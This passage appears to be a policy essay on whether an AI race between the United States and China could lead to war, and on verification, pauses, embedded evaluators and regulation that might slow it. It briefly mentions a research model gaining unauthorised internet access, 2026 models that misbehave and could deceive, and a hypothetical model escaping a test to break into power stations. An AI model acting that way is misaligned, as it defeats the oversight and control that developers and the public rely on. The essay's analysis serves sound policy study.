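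Other researchers soon criticized this result. *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), a blog post for students of international relations, explains that Wallace never published his index and that others could not reproduce it. The index could also count a rapid build-up by only one side as a race. Most of his evidence came from the two world wars, because he split each into many separate pairs of enemies. One of his cases was a dispute between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was already under way.

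In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) repeated the test on major-power disputes between 1816 and 1970, and most of the effect disappeared. Disputes that followed an arms race still became wars more often, but with only 13 such disputes, the difference could easily have been due to chance. In 1997 Susan Sample tested the competing definitions of an arms race in combination with the competing lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in each combination, even when she left out the contested world war cases. The blog post adds its own test of 2,324 confrontations between rival states, which counts only mutual build-ups that began before the confrontation.

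| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *simple tests for arms races war* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Sample's row comes from one of her comparisons, which uses Diehl's own definition of an arms race. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed one would have become wars, instead of 14. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. But arms races leave much unexplained. In the last row, nearly four fifths of the confrontations that followed a build-up did not become wars, and 180 of the 200 wars broke out without a build-up.

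The figures cover only states that were already in a dispute, so the table doesn't show whether arms races frighten rivals into avoiding disputes or cause more of them.

It is harder to tell whether arms races cause wars or states arm because they expect to fight. Eritrea and Ethiopia arguably began building up their forces in 1996, two years before they went to war. If a quarrel over territory made both the build-up and the war likely, the build-up may have done little to cause the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research into whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence, which gives little support to the old saying that a state that wants peace should prepare for war.

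These studies measure military spending, so their percentages don't apply directly to a race that is mostly between private companies. Judging whether an AI race is dangerous requires knowing why rivals sometimes fight when both would lose less by making a deal.

### Why a state might fight now to avoid a worse deal later

War destroys lives and property that both sides could otherwise keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of defeating its neighbour. Both states would be better off dividing what they are quarrelling over roughly 80 to 20 than fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked what could stop sensible leaders from finding such a deal.

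One obstacle is information that a state cannot safely share. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. It offered compromises, but the Russians refused them because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese could not correct this mistake, since the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Similarly, a government whose AI could break into an enemy's command network could prove this only by revealing the weakness it meant to exploit, which the enemy would then repair.

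The other main obstacle is that no court can make a state keep its promises. This matters most when one side is about to become stronger. Suppose states A and B dispute a region that brings in 100 a year. Both value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so all the income together is worth 1,000. A war would settle the dispute permanently and cost each side 150. A has a 40% chance of winning this year but, because of a new technology, a 70% chance from next year on.

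If B attacks now, it has a 60% chance of winning and can expect 600 − 150 = 450. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 300 − 150 = 150 to B, so A can demand almost everything and leave B just enough that it would gain nothing by fighting. Even if A lets B have the whole region this year, waiting is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 150 = 235 to B, so B does better by attacking now.

Both states would prefer to share the region equally for ever, which would be worth 500 to each, because B can expect only 450 from a war this year and A only 400 − 150 = 250. But next year A could expect 700 − 150 = 550 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 500. B knows this, so it does not trust A's offer to share equally, even if A is sincere.

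In Fearon's general version, A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂, δ is the value of next year's income compared with this year's, and c is B's cost of war measured in years of income. B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23 and the right side is 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015. If A's chance rose only from 40% to 45%, the left side would be 0.005, and B would wait. Six yearly steps of that size would bring A to the same 70% without ever giving B a reason to attack, because the two could adjust their bargain a little each year. Powell (2006) likewise concluded that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail. An intelligence explosion would therefore be more dangerous than the same progress spread over decades, even if the same country ended up ahead.

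In this account, B attacks because it fears the peace terms A will be able to impose, not because it expects A to invade. The two sides can fight even if they agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims. This differs from the usual security dilemma, in which states misjudge each other's intentions, so better communication would not solve it.

The expected losses from a war can deter B from attacking. Suppose B thinks there is a one in ten chance that the war would turn nuclear, which would add 10,000 to its losses. Its expected losses rise by 1,000, and the value of attacking falls to −550. B then does better by waiting, even if A takes the whole region next year and keeps it.

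### Why hidden programmes are dangerous

The example assumes that A will grow stronger whatever the two states do. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If B can see A start a weapons programme, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. A knows this, so it doesn't start the programme, and B has no need to attack.

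If B cannot see the programme, A may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them when it is too late for B to respond. B knows this, so it may attack without firm evidence, even if A is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States said that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

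Secrecy about AI could therefore lead to war, a harm that the race models leave out. In those models, a developer that does not know how far ahead its rival is may take too few safety precautions or too many, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model, a government with the same uncertainty may attack. AI is also harder to observe than most weapons programmes, because a company can use the same data centre to serve customers and to train a secret model.

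### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers that differ on how AGI would affect the risk of war. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers. In one, James Fearon asks whether AGI would undo the effects of nuclear weapons on war between great powers.

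Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's population, but a nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even if it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet no country can safely invade it. Faster economic growth or better drones would not change that. An attacker could escape the threat of retaliation only by destroying almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or intercepting almost all of those that survived.

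A successful first strike would require the attacker to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of machines would have to work correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose some of its movements at random. Even a superintelligent machine could not predict those random movements if it had no information about them. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested keeping missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal if the oceans became too easy to search.

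Fearon thinks defending against missiles is harder still. The other side can build more missiles or make them change course unpredictably, and it can also attack without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities in advance, just as criminals smuggle drugs.

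This is a good argument against the idea that the first country to reach AGI could quickly and safely conquer the others, but it depends on the other nuclear powers having time to protect their weapons. If AI took only months to make some of China's or Russia's missiles easier to find, new submarines would arrive years too late. Fearon accepts that such countermeasures could bring their own dangers, but doubts that a leader would gamble on a first strike before they were ready, because nobody could know how well the strike would work.

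Rendall and colleagues' more basic objection is to Fearon's reluctance to reason about a machine far beyond human understanding, which one can imagine doing anything. They reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as biological warfare would have been before anyone knew about viruses. They are right that Fearon cannot rule out such a machine, but they give no particular reason here to expect one that could disarm a nuclear power. A government deciding whether to start a war needs more than a possibility it cannot describe.

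Nuclear deterrence also protects some territory better than others. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. A government's nuclear threat is therefore much more credible when it is about to lose its capital than when the fight is over a distant island. AI that improved the aim of conventional missiles could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon calls this an ordinary change in military technology, though a war over Taiwan would still be among the most dangerous since 1945.

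He worries more about individuals and small groups who might use AGI to make biological weapons or spread distrust. Governments have a common interest in stopping them from making biological weapons, and somewhat less interest in stopping them from spreading distrust, since governments use propaganda themselves.

### How a crisis could get out of hand

Even if AI could not disarm a nuclear power, leaders might fear that it could. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

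According to Fearon's 1995 article, the advantage of striking first makes peace impossible when it is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. In the earlier example, ignoring any future shift in power, a war costs each side 15% of the region's value. Suppose each side wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if it is attacked. Attacking first is then worth 70 − 15 = 55% of the region, so each side needs at least that share to keep the peace. Those shares add up to 110%, so any division leaves at least one side better off attacking.

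Fearon thought such extreme cases were rare. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage can still make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. AI could have this effect if it made surprise attacks on command networks more powerful. Rendall and colleagues describe another danger, that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already secretly compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, as Russia and Japan did.

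Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides could react to each other faster than any leader could intervene, much as automated trading drove stock prices down within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But people decided when to escalate in those wars, so the record is weaker evidence about forces that respond without waiting for a person. The danger would be greatest if a state allowed AI to launch nuclear weapons, which several governments have promised not to do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to such a limit, because a weak state that was falling further behind might want a system that retaliates automatically. The Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction.

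Sarah Kreps thinks the slow, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. She therefore argues that rapid progress could make the world more stable, provided governments can roughly gauge each other's progress.

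Most of the benefit in Kreps's argument comes from openness, but a race gives governments reasons to hide their work. She recognises that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not. Without openness, rapid progress has the same effect as the sudden shift from 40% to 70% in the earlier example, because the weaker side has little time to adjust. Brundage points out that the position of leading companies already changes within weeks or months, while the superpowers took many years to develop the ideas and agreements that made the Cold War less dangerous. His case is stronger than hers on this point, although her warning about long periods of ignorance agrees with the work of Debs and Monteiro.

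These dangers are most likely to combine over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips. A government that thought the AI race was nearly over would care even more about who controlled the chip factories. Rendall and colleagues therefore think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, even if neither side attacked the other's AI projects.

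### Would either government attack the other's AI projects?

Mueller notes that the race will cause a war only if somebody wants to attack and deterrence fails. A government could be terrified of a rival's progress and still decide that an attack would make matters worse.

An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins to target data centres, power lines, chip factories, the AI models themselves or the researchers who build them. The owner of an AI project could not protect all these targets equally well, and strict security would slow the project. Mueller adds that even a small chance of success may make a cheap attack worth trying.

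Rendall and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop the other from running computers, which looks harmless. These reasons would be weaker if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war to prevent a much smaller change in the balance of power.

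China may also see little need for an attack. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to use them faster. This strategy would fit China's published plans. Mueller thinks it would make spying a priority and preventive attack counterproductive. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

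### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, using the vulnerability of AI projects to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

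If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying on it and secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or cooling with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the major powers were already in roughly this position. They wanted governments to build data centres away from cities and to agree on what each step would mean, so that a small act of sabotage would not turn into a war.

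The idea resembles the open version of Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a visible threat of attack prevents both the weapons programme and the war. It therefore works only if rivals can see what each other is doing. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether a new training method has made the chips inside ten times more effective. Brundage thinks signals visible from outside are unlikely to distinguish civilian from military use, or authorised from unauthorised use. Spies inside the companies could see more, but a state that relied on them would have to hide how much it knew, and a rival that did not realise how much the state knew would not be deterred.

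The sabotage also has to work. Data centres are vulnerable in some respects, because they need a great deal of electricity and their cooling equipment is hard to hide. Distance alone is weak protection, since in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. But a company with several data centres could move its work from one to another within days if it had kept a copy of the model, whereas a bombed city would take more than a year to recover. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. An attacker can usually hope only to delay a project. A government that expected to lose three months might carry on anyway, and one that expected sabotage would have a reason to spread its projects out and hide them.

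Finally, both sides have to know which actions would provoke an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but superintelligence would probably emerge from many small improvements. AI already does a crucial part of the engineering work at leading companies, so a rule against using AI to build better AI would prohibit existing projects that nobody has attacked. A limit on computing power would be clearer, but better methods would soon make it too high. If the limit is vague, a government may be attacked when it thought it was still within it.

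Covert sabotage makes this worse, because the victim may not know who is responsible. Training runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a frightened government might blame a rival for such a failure and retaliate. An open attack would avoid this confusion, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in such an attack, though it might make a leader more willing to order one.

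It is thus plausible that states will try sabotage, but it is a weak basis for lasting peace. It could become more reliable if governments let each other check their largest projects. However, they would then have most of what they needed for an agreement not to race.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Supporters of a race say the United States must build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China knows it, China has a very strong motive to stop the United States before it succeeds. If superintelligence would not give that advantage, winning matters much less, so there is less reason to accept the dangers of hurrying.

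Katzke and Futerman expect a race to increase the risk of people losing control of the AI, as well as the risk of war. They also think the winner's own democracy might not survive such a concentration of power. They conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", like the Stag Hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that neither built superintelligence, as long as it could be confident that the other was holding back.

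The argument's weak point is its assumption that both governments see the danger in the same way. If American leaders believed that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage and Chinese leaders thought this was science fiction, the United States might be able to win before China reacted. A supporter of racing could accept the rest of the argument and bet on this difference. That would be a bad bet if the American effort were as large and public as a new Manhattan Project, because China would be able to infer from it what American leaders believed.

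In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly because a long lead leaves time for safety work, a point Anthropic also makes. He thought the United States could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China stood by while the United States built the system, and then either accepted American terms or lost a confrontation without doing the United States more harm than it could bear.

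The three dangers that Rendall and colleagues identify give governments different incentives. Being overtaken harms one side and benefits the other, so fear of it makes each country speed up. War would hurt both, but a leader may hope that the other side will give way first. Loss of control could kill people in every country, whichever one built the AI, so a government that took this danger seriously would want its rival's AI to be safe too. The United States acted on similar reasoning in the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

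However, fear of losing can outweigh fear of a shared disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might accept a more than one in ten chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In the race models, such officials would have an enmity close to 1, the level at which competitors take the greatest risks.

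A strategy game called Intelligence Rising gives some idea of how people make these choices. Players act as leaders of governments and AI companies over several imaginary years, and decide what to research, what to keep secret and whether to cooperate. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described the patterns that organisers noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to make the imaginary world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them last. Theft and hacking mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

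The game is useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked, but it is weak evidence about how likely war is. The designers decided in advance that AI could become enormously powerful, so the players could not dismiss this as science fiction, as real leaders might. Nobody's family was at risk, and the organisers were reporting from memory, not from a controlled experiment. The finding that agreements are hard to keep is the most believable, because it fits Fearon's theory and a long history of broken treaties.

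### Data centres in the war with Iran

States have already damaged data centres in war. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Some of the company's cloud services in the region failed.

The strikes prove that a commercial data centre can become a target and that fairly cheap weapons can disable one. This supports the part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal that depends on data centres being vulnerable. Companies planning large AI facilities in the Gulf now have a reason to pay for air defences or spread their computers over more sites.

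The strikes are poor evidence that a country would go to war to stop an AI project. The war had started over other matters, and the buildings provided ordinary computing services to banks, shops and government offices. Mueller had already pointed out in the collection that AI facilities could be attacked in a war over something else, for instance by an enemy trying to weaken the economy or put pressure on the government. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the strikes are also weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb a data centre in the United States or China, which do.

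The attacks on Iran are a closer parallel to a preventive strike on AI. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites to stop the country from becoming able to build a bomb. The programme had been under suspicion for decades, its sites were known, and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese AI project might also be at known sites, but it would not have been under suspicion for decades, and either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The bombing also did not settle the dispute, since the two sides were at war again within a year.

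## What can slow a race between rivals who distrust each other?

Rivals can slow a race if each can check that the others are slowing down too, and if the checks don't reveal so much that they become dangerous themselves. AI companies made some progress on such checks in 2026 by letting outside evaluators work in their offices. The United States and China had agreed only to talk and to warn each other about accidents.

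### The trouble with inspections

Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its commitments. A government that wants to prove it is keeping an arms agreement can let foreign inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why governments seldom do this, even though arms races cost both sides a lot. They concluded that inspectors learn more than they need to check compliance. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also reveal how best to attack it.

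A simplified version of their model shows how narrow the room for agreement can be. Suppose state B has promised state A not to build a new weapon. Each year, B could secretly try to build it at a cost of 2, with a 10% chance of success. The weapon would be worth 200 to B, and both states value next year's gains at 90% of this year's. A year of cheating is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 200 − 2 = 16 to B.

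By avoiding an arms race, the agreement saves the two states 50 between them, and A can offer B some or all of this as a reward for compliance. B loses the reward if A catches it, or if it succeeds, because A will notice the finished weapon. If τ is A's chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt and B's reward is the full 50, B's expected loss from cheating is

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 50.

With spies alone, A might detect one attempt in ten. The loss is then about 8.6, which is less than 16, so B would cheat and A has no reason to sign. If inspections raise the chance of detection to one in two, the loss is about 24.8 and B complies. B then needs a reward of only about 32, which leaves 18 for A. But suppose the inspectors learn so much about B's defences that an attack would leave A more than 18 better off than having no agreement. A would then do better to attack, so B keeps the inspectors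 out.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three contests that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful limits of that period covered only the largest warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

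Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors see. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could measure and X-ray large containers leaving the gates but could not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah on similar terms.

### The germ weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

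The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident, but they did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

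Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured their old weapons sites and found that they had stopped. An earlier visit might have removed one justification for the Soviet programme, though the generals and institute directors who depended on it would have had other reasons to continue.

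Governments have since tried and failed to add inspections. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years in arguments over access, especially to Russian military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for all members, arguing that inspectors would endanger its defensive research and companies' trade secrets and still miss cheats.

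Biology is hard to inspect because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is harder when a technology's military uses are difficult to tell from its civilian ones, and when armies and businesses have built it widely into their work. Both conditions apply to AI. A data centre looks the same whether it is used to serve customers or to plan cyberattacks, and an inspector with enough access to tell the difference might be able to steal the model.

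### What would make companies cooperate?

Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they also keep secrets and suspect each other. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, listed five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Each company trusts the others to be careful, gains a lot if all of them are careful, loses a lot if none of them is, loses little if it is the only careful one, and gains little by exploiting a careful rival.

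The Stag Hunt shows how these conditions work together. Suppose a developer gets 4 if both it and its rival take care, 3 if it hurries while its rival takes care, 2 if both hurry, and 1 if it takes care while its rival hurries. It does better by taking care if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If taking care alone gave it 1.5 instead, for instance because some customers stayed loyal, that threshold would fall to one third.

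In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he thinks competition can supply some of the missing rewards for responsible practices. He calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

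This is plausible for practices that a recruit can see, such as publishing safety research. It is less plausible for an extra month of testing, because outsiders wouldn't notice if a company skipped it. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has to help speed up the race to gain the influence it hopes to use to improve it.

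In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more drastic promise, to stop competing with any careful project with suitable values that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Rivals could not rely on this promise because OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and in late 2026 it was still competing with all of them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside a company can check its safety practices without revealing its secrets to competitors, who need only the evaluator's conclusions. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps towards slowing down, starting with such embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He regards the evaluators as the key to checking any promise to slow down.

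According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

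METR's presence in both companies is useful because a developer that would never believe a rival's statement about its own safety tests might believe METR. METR could also notice if one company had quietly dropped a precaution that the other kept. However, six people cannot follow everything in a company with thousands of employees, and a delayed report may come too late to affect a model's release.

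Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, which METR lacks, and even they sometimes fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them. Embedded evaluators can tell the public that a company is breaking its word, which is an improvement on 2025, but someone else has to enforce the company's commitments.

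### How much do the delays of 2026 achieve?

OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks in August 2026. It paused all training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses gave OpenAI enough time to repair particular faults.

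Anthropic's delay had a broader purpose, to improve security and alignment. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training of its next model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

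In its December reaction to the essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The low estimate makes sense because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay, as does all work at other companies. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take more than a hundred such delays, if their effects simply added up.

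So critics are right that the pauses are too short to slow the whole field. The six weeks could still make Anthropic's next model safer, and they will give its researchers more time to find out what the current models do wrong. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too simple to deceive anyone or act for long on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways worth studying, so extra time is more useful to safety researchers now than it was in 2023.

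### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A long delay would hurt each company less if its rivals delayed too, but American law makes that hard to arrange. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to hold back their best products closely resembles one. Good intentions are a poor defence under the Act. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court rejected the argument and held that Congress should decide whether competition was bad for safety.

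*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how a joint pause might work. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the work concerned and tells the others, who stop similar work until they have adequate precautions. The proposal has four versions:

- each developer decides for itself, under public pressure;
- developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions;
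- one auditor tests everybody's models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails;
- the law requires the tests and the pause.

The first version carries little legal risk but leaves a careful company at a disadvantage if the others carry on. The second is the most vulnerable to an antitrust case. The third, a shared auditor, would keep competitors from talking directly, but they would still be agreeing to obey the auditor, and antitrust law could apply to that agreement. The fourth avoids the problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

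American companies are allowed to lobby the government together for an arrangement that they could not legally make privately. This helps explain why the employees who wanted a way to slow AI development addressed their July 2026 statement to the government. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would have to be narrow because companies would be tempted to describe an ordinary cartel as a safety measure.

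### What Washington has done

President Trump and technology companies took a step towards common rules on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean any AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would need them. A more serious weakness is that the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave whenever it wants.

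Three proposals in Congress would go further: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

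None of the three bills had become law by December 4. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto what it passes. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to this list.

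David Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, objects that leading companies ask for rules that protect their lead. Anthropic had the strongest public model when Amodei made his proposal. A law that slowed everyone equally would keep Anthropic in front, and large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. But a limit that applied only above a high level of capability would restrict the leaders first and let others catch up. Anthropic also accepted a six-week delay before any law required one, which is some evidence against the objection, though the sacrifice was small. A good test of its motives would be whether it supported rules that burdened it more than its rivals. The objection is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the details, but it does not show that the rules would be bad for safety.

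### The talks between the United States and China

American rules would not bind Chinese companies. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, argues that coordination among democracies is therefore not enough and that verification has to work between rivals who hardly trust each other.

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that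 there were no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the smaller steps were worthwhile.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a model escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into American power stations, the break-in would look like a Chinese attack, and a prompt explanation from Beijing might stop Washington from retaliating. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The channel also works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

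Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle these details in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the talks as saying that there was too little time in September. The account expected the next session to cover what counts as a serious risk, which incidents governments must report and how soon, and how to involve more countries.

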